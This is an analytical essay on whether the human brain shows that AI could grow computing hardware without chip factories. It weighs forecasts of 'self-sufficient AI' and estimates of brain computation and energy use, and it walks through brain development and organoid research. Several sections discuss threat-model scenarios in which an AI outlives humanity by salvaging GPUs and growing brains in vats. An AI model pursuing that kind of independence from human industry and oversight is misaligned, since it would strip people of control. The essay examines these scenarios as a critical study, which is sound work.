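# The human brain as evidence that advanced computers could be grown without chip factories

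## The argument and the dispute it belongs to

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Its nerve cells, or neurons, signal by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and the signals reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, uses a figure of at least 100 trillion synapses per brain in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). People who compare brains with computers often count the spikes that pass through synapses each second and convert the count into FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with decimals), the usual measure of computing speed.

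The human brain grows from a single cell, using food, water and oxygen, and assembles itself without a factory. Computer chips are made in some of the most elaborate factories in the world. Several writers on AI risk infer from this contrast that advanced computers do not, in principle, need chip factories, since one kind of advanced computer, the brain, already grows without them. They treat the brain as an existence proof, an actual example showing that something is possible, whether or not anyone knows how to make it. The inference bears on a practical dispute about whether AI systems could ever keep running without people.

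### Why chip factories come into it

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in many layers on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. For each layer, a machine prints the circuit pattern onto the silicon, usually with light. This step, called lithography, largely determines how fine the circuits can be. Other machines then etch away or add material, following the pattern. The process tolerates almost no error. In the most advanced chips, the transistor gates, which switch current on and off, are less than a hundred atoms across, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

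A chip factory depends on a long chain of other industries. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) lists what AI systems would have to do to extend their own hardware: extract high-purity quartz from specialised mines, make it into wafers, turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build both the buildings to house the chips and the power sources to run them. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in making cutting-edge chips, had more than 70,000 staff. He also said that ASML, the Dutch company that builds lithography machines, depended on suppliers of unusual parts that nobody else makes because they have no other use.

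Some of what these people know isn't written down anywhere. Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, made this point in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with the machines and textbooks left behind, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them.

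An AI in that position would be even worse off. It could run on existing chips only until the last one failed, because it could not replace them. On this view, an AI that understood its situation would have a strong reason to keep human industry running.

Such an AI would have to be what Cotra, who works at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, calls self-sufficient. She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry, such that the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. The population must be able to grow, not merely survive. Knowing how to do the work is not enough either. Cotra notes that if AIs knew how to run a power station but people still did the work, the AIs might struggle to build and deploy enough robots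 once the people had gone.

Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and that it is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10 per cent, gives fifty years as his median, and leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so her forecast implies a very large change in a short time.

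The two forecasts differ mostly because Lee and Cotra disagree about robots and know-how. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and in his experience working prototypes take many years to become cheap, durable and easy to repair. He also expects some tasks to keep needing people. A robot may do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Cotra answers that companies have a financial motive to train AI systems on the tasks that hold up chip production, and that more capable systems could learn an unfamiliar job as people do, by doing it badly at first and improving through trial and error. Both are arguing about whether machines could take over the existing way of making chips, a question the argument from brains tries to avoid.

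### The argument from brains

Byrnes gives the argument in its plainest form. An AI that had mastered synthetic biology, the engineering of living cells, could grow brains in vats and have remotely operated robots feed and tend them. He is answering an imagined opponent who holds that an AI would always need people, because chip factories take too much labour to run, supply and maintain, and an AI that could only scavenge old chips would eventually run out. Byrnes pictures warehouses holding millions of brains, each too large to fit in a skull, cooled with liquid just above freezing and linked by radio to a robot body somewhere else. Elsewhere he argues that because brains exist, it is possible to grow brain-like computing devices that assemble themselves, in vats, from materials as common as plants and oxygen. He says this while granting, for the sake of argument, that no exotic nanotechnology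 will ever work.

Written out with its unstated steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A human brain does human-level information processing.
2. A human brain grows from a single cell, out of common materials, without a fab.
3. What grows in nature without a designer, a capable enough engineer could also grow on purpose.
4. Hardware grown in this way could do the work for which an AI now needs chips.
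5. An AI could have such hardware working before its supply of chips gave out.

Conclusion: an AI could keep itself going without fabs.

Premises 1 and 2 are observations. Together they establish Claim 1, that grown computation is possible, which none of the writers discussed here disputes.

Premise 3 is Claim 2, that someone could grow it on purpose. Here that means growing a brain-sized organ and keeping it alive outside a body in order to compute. There are no natural examples of this, since human reproduction produces brains only inside children. The heart, lungs, gut and immune system support a brain in a body, and Byrnes's robots would have to do the work of all of them.

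Claim 3, that a grown brain could do the work chips do, is premise 4, and it can be read in two ways. An AI might want to run its own program on the new hardware, as it can on any new chip once somebody copies the files across. Or it might settle for a separate mind that learns from scratch and then works on its behalf. Byrnes's picture of brains with robot bodies fits the separate mind better, and that version is easier to believe because a human brain can learn to do skilled work. But if the AI's last chips fail and only the brains it trained remain, it has left successors, and whether it has itself survived is at least debatable.

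Premise 5 is the same as Claim 4, that the hardware could be ready in time. It is the only one of the four claims with a deadline.

Someone can accept Claim 1 about brains and still reject Claim 4, as the example of fusion power shows. The Sun runs on fusion, so nobody doubts that fusion can release energy, and engineers have brought it about in bombs since the 1950s and more recently in laboratories. But no fusion plant yet supplies a town with electricity. If a town's coal were going to run out next winter, its council could be certain that fusion powers the Sun and still put the chance of fusion heating the town by then at practically zero.

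How hard Claim 4 is depends on how long the old chips would last, and that depends on how many of them an AI needs. Byrnes is optimistic on both counts. He cites reports that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, last for decades, and he expects an AI to keep its supply clean and cool and to salvage hundreds of millions more from homes and data centres. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he gives a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician, at human speed. He calls this a feeling that he could easily imagine changing. He also says that if every robot an AI operated needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, the story in which a few robots rebuild an industry from scrap "basically falls apart". The salvaged chips would then support far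 fewer AIs, with far less labour to spare for growing anything.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that an AI would not need to be able to run fabs. It would still need power stations, robots and spare parts, and the robots that tend the vats also contain chips.

### Which claim each author needs

Byrnes is not alone in reasoning from living things to future machines, but other writers rest much less weight on brains than he does.

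Shulman comes closest to this argument but doesn't accept all of it. He told Patel that he takes biological brains as "very relevant data points about what's possible with computing and intelligence". Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks, each with a brain, so computers would be very cheap if people could make them as efficiently as flies make brains. This is Claim 1 with an added point about speed. He then gives a reason to doubt Claim 3. Fabs make chips to an exact design, and anyone can copy a trained AI onto them. A brain's connections form partly at random, no two brains are alike, and a brain has no port for loading a file. He says a grown computer that could not take a copy of an existing AI would be less valuable than a GPU. His own forecast of rapid industrial growth is based on robots and converted car factories, and he prefers not to rely on anything more exotic.

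*The industrial explosion*, a paper by researchers at Forethought, also uses fruit flies, but to estimate how fast a population of self-copying machines could ever double. Fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and since flies have brains, the paper takes them as "proof of concept that biological replicators with brains can double in days". Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. The paper also uses the human body to show that something like a humanoid robot can consist mostly of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so that energy rather than rare materials would set the eventual limit on numbers. This reasoning needs Claims 1 and 2, but it needs Claim 2 mainly for bodies, because some of the machines the paper considers would receive instructions from AIs, which could run on ordinary chips. The paper concedes in a footnote, much as Shulman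 does, that any chip can execute software in machine code, whereas there is no "fruit-fly-readable code" that every fly's brain could interpret.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues from algae rather than grown brains. It describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Every alga contains ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins to genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently clever AI could use ribosomes to make better tools, and use those tools to make machines stronger and faster than anything alive. This requires a very strong form of Claim 2, in which the engineer goes well beyond what nature has grown. Claims 3 and 4 would then be easier to establish, because the AI would be designing its hardware instead of adapting an organ that evolved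 for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it". They think an AI would manage it because they make a separate judgement, that the difficulty lies mostly in the thinking and that testing would not take long.

Cotra allows for a biological route, but her forecast does not depend on it. She ends her description of self-sufficient AI by suggesting that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours out of elements like carbon and oxygen. In the debate with Lee she treats this as a separate route from humanoid robots and says it is hard to give it a very low probability. For the biological route to come first, and within her ten years, all four claims would have to be true. Her forecast rests instead on her expectation that companies will automate physical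 work and software together, so it could be right even if Claims 2 to 4 were false. Lee does not rule out the biological route either, but he suspects it would take a different kind of technology and decades of development. He notes that engineers who can build aeroplanes are nowhere near building a bird.

The short essay *Alternative to GPUs?* considers whether brains grown in the laboratory, wired to control machines and trained by artificial neural networks, might one day replace GPUs as the main ingredient of AI. It gives the same reason as Byrnes, that nature already runs such computations on organic material that reproduces itself. This proposal needs all of Claim 3, because the brains would replace the chips. It does not need Claim 4 in the same way, since people and their fabs would still be there while the technology matured.

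Only Byrnes, then, needs every one of the claims, because he is answering the objection that an AI would run out of working chips. Growing a brain in a vat answers that objection only if the brain works before the salvaged chips fail. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, objects that such brains would take too long to train. Byrnes accepts that training would be slow but replies that the AI in his scenario has decades. He also thinks an AI could make chips by a much simpler route than today's industry does, for instance with electron beams, which draw finer patterns than light but so slowly that the AI would need warehouses full of machines. So if nobody could grow a useful brain in time, this argument would fail, but Byrnes would still have an answer to the objection about fabs.

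## How much the brain computes, and on how much power

Writers who compare brains with computers usually quote the brain's power use, about 20 watts, and an estimate of its computing speed in FLOP/s. Published figures for the power differ by less than a factor of two, while serious estimates of the speed differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### The 20 watts

The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, so physiologists can calculate its power from how fast it takes up either one from the blood. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or a little over 19 watts. Measured by oxygen use, the brain accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy intake but only about 2 per cent of its mass. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, puts the energy share at 20 per cent and adds that brain tissue uses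 ten times as much energy per gram as muscle.

Some papers give lower figures, such as 15 watts in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* and 12 in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. Twelve watts looks too low for the whole brain, because *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, uses about that much alone (62 grams of glucose, or 249 kilocalories, a day for its 16 billion neurons). The same budget per neuron fits mammals from mice to macaques, so a grown brain with twice as many cortical neurons would probably need about twice the power. This matters for Byrnes's scenario, in which the brains in vats are too large to fit in a skull.

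The brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy on effortful tasks than at rest, according to a research review by Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). For a brain that uses 20 watts, that is about one extra watt. A brain grown as a computer would therefore need nearly its full power even when idle.

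Most of the brain's energy goes to keeping neurons ready to signal and to the signals themselves. A neuron pumps charged atoms across its outer membrane, which creates a voltage between inside and outside. During a spike, some of these atoms rush back through the membrane, and the neuron then has to pump them out again. Lennie estimated in 2003 that maintaining neurons' resting voltage used 28 per cent of the cortex's energy. Spikes used 13 per cent, and pumping the charged atoms back afterwards used another 13 per cent. Maintaining the resting voltage of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, used a further 10 per cent. These figures are cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training.

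Very little of the energy goes to computation in a narrow sense. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, separate the energy used for computing from the energy used for communicating, which means carrying signals from one place to another. The 0.2 watts is less than 2 per cent of the 12 watts for the whole cortex, though this ratio is only rough because the two estimates come from different accounts of the cortex's energy. Levy and Calvert nevertheless consider it a large use of energy, and argue that it is optimal once the energy used for communication is counted.

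The 20 watts covers only the brain itself. If the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, the whole body uses about 100 watts at rest, and the brain normally cannot work without the other 80. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so producing 100 watts of food takes something like 10 kilowatts of sunlight, not counting the energy used for tractors, transport and cooking. A grown brain would have no muscles to feed, but its life support (oxygen, nutrients, warmth, sterility and waste removal) would need pumps and cooling. A chip's rated power also leaves out the cooling plant and the rest of the computer.

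### From synapses to FLOP/s

No instrument measures the brain's FLOP/s, because neurons don't do arithmetic on numbers with decimals. Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a human brain can. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the smallest number that would do.

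He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He most trusts the usual one, which multiplies the number of spikes through synapses by the number of arithmetic operations needed to imitate each one.

The calculation starts with the number of synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the total is roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The count is uncertain because synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, show up only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death.

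The estimate also depends on the number of spikes that reach each synapse per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing speed assumed average rates near that. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even these rates may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Lennie calculated that the brain's energy supply could sustain an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second in the cortex, and that 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

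The last factor is the arithmetic needed for each spike at each synapse. A spike arriving at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer could imitate that with one addition, or 1 FLOP. In a real neuron, though, the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the researcher Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP to model this change. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as a high figure, which allows for details that nobody has yet identified.

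| Factor | Low | High | Spread of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10-fold |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 100-fold |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 10,000-fold |
| Result, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | |

Modeling the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. For 10¹¹ neurons, a very simple rule checked every 10 milliseconds takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a detailed electrical model updated every tenth of a millisecond takes about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith's estimate for learning, the process by which synapses change strength, also has an upper end of 10¹⁷. The three calculations give nearly the same range, but he says that he did not make them independently. He began with 1 FLOP per spike and then noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover most of the complications.

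He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. He also says neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it. Moravec assumed ten detections of edges or movement per fibre per second, at 100 calculations each. This gives 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina and, scaled up, about 10¹⁴ for the brain. Researchers have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. One recent neural-network model of it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to predict a single output cell for one second, twenty times Moravec's estimate for the entire retina, although the computation per cell falls when one network covers many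 cells. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting spikes, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

### Lower and higher estimates

Byrnes thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the cortex's large cells. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second is closer to the truth than 1, and that 1 FLOP per spike is enough.

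He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because simulating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop, for instance, can multiply two numbers with far less computation than it would need to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. His example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but PCs of 25 megahertz could already play the same games well enough. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a 2017 graphics chip. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one FLOP for each transistor at each tick of its clock would estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do.

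Byrnes admits that he states the factor of 100 without justification. Only someone who understood the brain's methods could achieve that saving, and such understanding was still far off when Carlsmith wrote. Biologists had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by 1986, but nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

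The true requirement could also be higher. Carlsmith's method counts arithmetic only when a spike arrives. If a simulation has to update every synapse every millisecond, it needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. The largest estimate he examines closely is based on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, simulating 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

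He does not treat this as strong evidence, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could do the job. He also points out that a system can be less capable than the computer needed to predict it. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other work. This is a good objection, and it applies to every figure in this debate that comes from simulating neurons.

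The choice of figure affects one part of Byrnes's case, his hope that an AI could keep running for decades on salvaged chips. The gaming card he considers does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one or two cards are enough. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ it needs 12, and at 10¹⁷ about 1,200. Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, but raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised some 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes is more than the card's memory can hold, but Byrnes kept his original forecast.

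### The brain and a chip, per watt

Dividing Carlsmith's range by 20 watts gives between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per watt. Nvidia rates the B200, a widely used chip for AI data centres, at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second on up to 1,000 watts, which is 4.5 × 10¹² per watt. At the low end of the brain's range, the chip is nine times more efficient, and at the high end the brain is more than 1,000 times more efficient. With Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s they are about equal, and with 10¹⁵ the brain is ahead by a factor of 11. On these numbers, whether the brain is vastly more efficient than any computer, as people often say, depends on whose estimate is used.

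The chip's side of the comparison also varies. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses Frontier, a supercomputer that did 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per watt, less than a fiftieth of the B200's figure. Frontier is older, its power figure is for a whole machine, and its FLOP/s are for 64-bit numbers, which need much more circuitry than eight-bit ones. Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be precise enough to imitate a synapse.

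A chip's rated speed also applies only when the numbers are already where the chip needs them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures according to which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. Many AI programs therefore use far more energy per useful operation than the rating suggests. In the brain, a synapse both stores information and acts on it, so moving data takes less energy, though long-distance signalling still takes a lot.

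The brain's FLOP/s figure estimates what a computer would need to imitate the brain, whereas a chip's figure counts operations the chip performs. A person with a pencil takes several seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers, so the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can't be used to run other programs. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s may be a mismeasurement. Comparing the energy a person and an AI use to do the same job would be more informative.

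### How close the brain is to physical limits

Some writers think the brain is close to as efficient as physics allows. They usually start from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat a device must release when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power about 10²² erasures a second. Carlsmith uses this type of calculation to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, though he does not consider the method conclusive.

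Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's wiring is near the physical limit on energy efficiency, not just within it. He concludes that, given its layout, the wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed to carry its signals. He leaves open whether the layout itself is efficient, and treats that as a question about circuits and algorithms.

Byrnes gives little weight to arguments from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had written that he would be surprised if biology had not found a way of computing within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. Byrnes replies that an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, uses energy in proportion to its length if it has no insulating sheath. But it only moves a bit from one place to another, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for that.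 He also cites Carlsmith's figure that a typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the Landauer limit as heat. If the brain were near the limit, each spike would have to do millions of FLOP of work that no better design could avoid, and he doesn't believe that. Laughlin and colleagues had estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum.

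Much of this disagreement comes from measuring the brain against different minimums. Cannell takes the brain's wires as given and asks for the least energy needed to send signals along them. Byrnes asks for the least energy needed to do the same computation with any wiring. The brain could be close to Cannell's minimum and far above Byrnes's, and the low energy use that Levy and Calvert report for computation is compatible with both.

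How close the brain comes to the physical limits of efficiency matters for forecasting how much better than brains future chips could become, but not for the argument about fabs. Even if the brain wastes 99.9 per cent of its energy and a perfect device could do the same thinking on 0.02 watts, the brain still does it on 20 watts and still grew without a factory. If the brain is instead as efficient as physics allows, that doesn't make it any easier to grow one on purpose, get it to do the work of chips or have it ready in time. The argument also doesn't depend on the power being exactly 20 watts. A million grown brains at 20 watts each would use 20 megawatts, about as much as the Frontier supercomputer. If life support multiplied that by five, they would need 100 megawatts, which an ordinary power station can supply.

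Premise 1 therefore holds without an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP/s. People write software, design aircraft and prove theorems with an organ that uses about 20 watts, inside a body that uses about 100 at rest. This shows that an organ that has grown in a body and learned for years can think at a human level on about 20 watts.

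## How a brain grows, and what its growth requires

Every human brain so far has grown inside a body. Whether someone could grow one in a vat, as Claim 2 requires, depends on how much the brain's own cells contribute to its growth and how much the rest of the body does.

### From one cell to a brain

A fertilised egg divides repeatedly, and after about 13 days the embryo is an oval two cell layers thick. Over the following week, cells from the upper layer move through a slit along the embryo's midline and spread out underneath, which turns two layers into three. *The Basics of Brain Development* (Stiles and Jernigan, 2010) describes how this movement starts the nervous system. A cluster of cells at one end of the slit releases a chemical signal. Cells moving past respond by making a protein, and when the protein reaches the cells above them, those cells turn into neural progenitors, the stem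 cells that produce the brain. Cells that pass early cause the tissue above them to become forebrain, and later ones cause it to become hindbrain or spinal cord.

Between days 20 and 27, a ridge rises on each side of the progenitors, and the two ridges fold inwards and fuse into a hollow neural tube. The embryo is then 3 to 5 millimetres long. The front of the tube swells into the brain and the rest becomes the spinal cord.

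Until about day 42, each progenitor divides into two progenitors, so their number doubles each round. After that, more and more of them divide into one progenitor and one neuron, and neurons never divide again. The cortex has nearly all its neurons by about day 108. A cortex of 16 billion neurons therefore gains, on average, about 2,800 a second for more than nine weeks. The brain must produce neurons faster than this, because many die before birth.

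Most neurons form next to the tube's hollow centre, then climb outwards along fibres that progenitors stretch from the centre to the brain's surface. Each new wave of neurons passes the one before it, so the cortex's six layers form from the inside out. The neurons stop near the surface, where other cells release a protein called Reelin. In animals with defective Reelin, the neurons pile up without forming layers.

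Once in place, a neuron extends its axon. The tip of the axon, the growth cone, moves towards some chemicals and away from others. Biologists found several of these chemicals by observing which way axons grew when there were alternatives. *Neuronal guidance genes in health and diseases* describes one experiment in which they laid tissue from a chick's retina on alternating stripes of membrane from the front and back of the brain region where its axons normally end. Axons from one side of the retina avoided the stripes from the back, which led to the discovery of the ephrins, a family of repelling proteins. Blood vessels respond to the same families of chemicals as axons, according to *Neural Regulation of Vascular Development*.

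Some of the brain's wiring needs temporary neurons. Axons carrying signals from the senses reach the cortex around week 22 of pregnancy but do not yet connect to their final targets. For about four weeks they connect to a layer of neurons beneath it, which in turn connects to the cortex. If this layer sends no signals, the normal wiring does not form. When the wiring is complete, most of the temporary neurons die.

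A brain region normally loses half or more of its neurons as it develops, and in some parts of the cortex cell death reaches 70 per cent. Neurons take up protective proteins from the cells they connect to, so neurons without effective connections are more likely to die.

The brain also makes far more synapses than it keeps. *Development of prefrontal cortex* (Kolk and Rakic, 2021) reports that synapse density in the front of the human cortex peaks at about three and a half years of age, at almost double the adult level, then falls into a person's twenties. *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III* puts the fall from childhood through adolescence at about 40 per cent. Activity helps determine which connections survive. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months and found that very few cells in the visual cortex then responded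 to that eye. A brain in a vat would therefore need suitable signals as well as food, or its connections would develop abnormally.

### The genome as a growth procedure

The human genome contains far less information than the wiring it produces. *The complete sequence of a human genome* counts 3,054,815,472 letters of DNA in the cell's nucleus. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome comes to about 764 megabytes, roughly the capacity of a compact disc.

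A list of the brain's connections would be much longer than the genome. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits, so naming the receiving neuron for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of any synapse. Most neurons connect to others nearby, but this doesn't shorten the list much. If every synapse had to land on one of the nearest million neurons, naming the neuron would still take 20 bits, and the list would take 250 terabytes.

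*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) makes this calculation with slightly different numbers and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, not a diagram of the finished wiring. The worm *C. elegans* is an exception, since a table with one bit for each possible pair of its 302 neurons takes about 91,000 bits and its genome could hold about 200 million. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

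A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether compact rules can also produce a useful network. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 adjustable connections to recognise handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second network, about a three-hundredth of the size, to generate the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. With these generated strengths, the large network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own. When the small network was a thousandth of the large one's size, the figure was 79 per cent. Shuffling the generated strengths reduced accuracy to chance.

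This experiment shows that a short set of rules can carry a skill, but only at compressions of up to about a thousandfold, while the genome's compression is hundreds of thousands-fold. The rules for digits did not help the network learn to recognise clothing. When the team repeated the method with photographs, the network performed better at the start than one with random connections, but learned no faster.

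All this makes part of Claim 2 easier. Someone who wanted to grow a human brain would not need to know how it is wired, because nearly every human cell with a nucleus already contains the growth procedure. Changing the design would be much harder. Two proteins, Emx2 and Pax6, occur in opposite gradients along the developing cortex, and their balance helps to determine which area forms where. When biologists blocked Emx2 in mice, the visual areas shrank and the areas for touch and movement grew. An engineer who wanted to change one feature would have to alter the growth procedure without damaging anything else. Byrnes's brains, which are too big for a skull, would need changes of this kind.

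### What the body supplies

Genes have no effect until a cell reads them and uses them to make proteins. A fertilised egg already has the equipment for this, including ribosomes, membranes and a store of proteins, nearly all of it from the mother. Every known cell came from earlier cells. The single cell from which a brain grows is therefore already a working machine, and nobody knows how to build one from raw materials.

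Getting living human cells is a small obstacle as long as laboratories exist, because they keep human stem cells in liquid nitrogen and can turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells. It would matter more in Byrnes's scenario, in which an AI starts again after everyone has died. Liquid nitrogen evaporates, so storage tanks need refilling every few weeks or months. An AI that reached the tanks too late might have only the cells of other animals to work with.

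The growing brain also depends on organs outside it. Before birth, the placenta passes oxygen and food from the mother's blood to the child's and carries waste the other way. The brain's own blood vessels develop around the fifth week of pregnancy, according to *The Triad of Blood–Brain Barrier Integrity*, before the cortex has produced its first neurons. Vessels also bring hormones and immune cells, and according to the review *Organoids*, the cells lining them give the surrounding tissue signals specific to each organ. Early in pregnancy the child relies on its mother's thyroid hormone, which the body makes from iodine, and a severe lack of iodine can cause lasting intellectual disability. Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, also arise outside the neural tissue and migrate in.

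| Need | In the body | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and food | Placenta before birth, lungs and gut after it, blood vessels throughout | Liquid that soaks in from the surface, or that a pump drives through vessels |
| Hormones and growth signals | Placenta, glands, neighbouring tissues | Purified proteins and other chemicals added to the liquid |
| Waste removal | Placenta, then kidneys, liver and lungs | Fresh liquid, or an artificial kidney |
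| Defence against infection | Skin and immune system | Sterile equipment, filtered air, antibiotics |
| Meaningful activity | Senses and muscles | Electrodes, light or chemicals |

"Without factories" is accurate if it means without chip factories. A mother's body does the work listed in the right-hand column, and her body grew in the same way, so people with food can keep producing brains indefinitely. A vat isn't grown this way, so somebody has to manufacture the pumps, filters and purified proteins, although none of these requires lithography.

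The least radical way to grow a human brain without a mother would be to grow the rest of the child's body with it. In 2017 Emily Partridge and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept very premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of artificial amniotic fluid. They connected each umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen to the blood, and the lambs' own hearts pumped it. The lambs' brains continued to grow normally. But the lambs had already spent most of their development in their mothers, and they had whole bodies, while Byrnes imagines brains without bodies.

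### Brain tissue without a body

Brain cells can organise themselves outside a body. In 2013 Madeline Lancaster and colleagues in Vienna let human stem cells form clumps, moved them into a liquid that favoured neural tissue, set them in droplets of Matrigel, a protein gel extracted from mouse tumours, and kept the droplets moving in a spinning vessel. The cells formed organoids, small pieces of tissue in which progenitors surrounded fluid-filled cavities and neurons migrated outwards, much as in an embryo. Within about two months the largest were 4 millimetres across. They then stopped growing but survived for at least ten months.

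Without guidance, such organoids develop a mixture of brain regions that varies from one organoid to the next. Biologists can add signalling chemicals to steer the tissue towards one region, which makes the results more uniform but less like a whole brain. In *The Physical Basis of Prediction*, a proposal for training organoids, Hill (2025) says they typically need at least 60 to 90 days in culture before they have the network activity that learning requires.

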